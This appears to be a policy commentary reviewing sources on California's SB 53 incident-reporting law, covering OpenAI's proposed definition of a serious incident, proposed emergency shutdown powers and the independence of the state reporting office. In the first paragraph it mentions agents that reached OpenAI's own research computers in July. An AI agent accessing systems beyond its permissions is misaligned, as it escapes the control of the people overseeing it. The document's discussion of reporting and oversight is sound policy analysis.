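*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted a serious incident to mean conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of doing the damage. But it would not cover the agents that reached OpenAI's own research computers in July, because OpenAI is not a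 third party to itself. A company should report those cases too, because they can be the first sign that its controls are failing.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommended broader incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, but the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A shutdown power could make companies less willing to report ambiguous results, so there is a case for having them report near misses to a separate body, as pilots do.

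*Trust but Verify* (2026), which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need, and discusses how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. One contributor now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and another at the California office that receives the reports, which shows how hard it will be to keep such a system independent. Experts in a small field will often move between companies and government, and the office needs people who understand the technology. The office could at least publish its rules for sorting reports and keep staff away from cases involving a recent employer.

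California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Office of Emergency Services must remove the companies' names, but there are so few frontier developers that any detailed description may identify one. If the office reports no incidents, that will be weak evidence that the year was safe, since even the Hugging Face break-in did not count as a critical safety incident.
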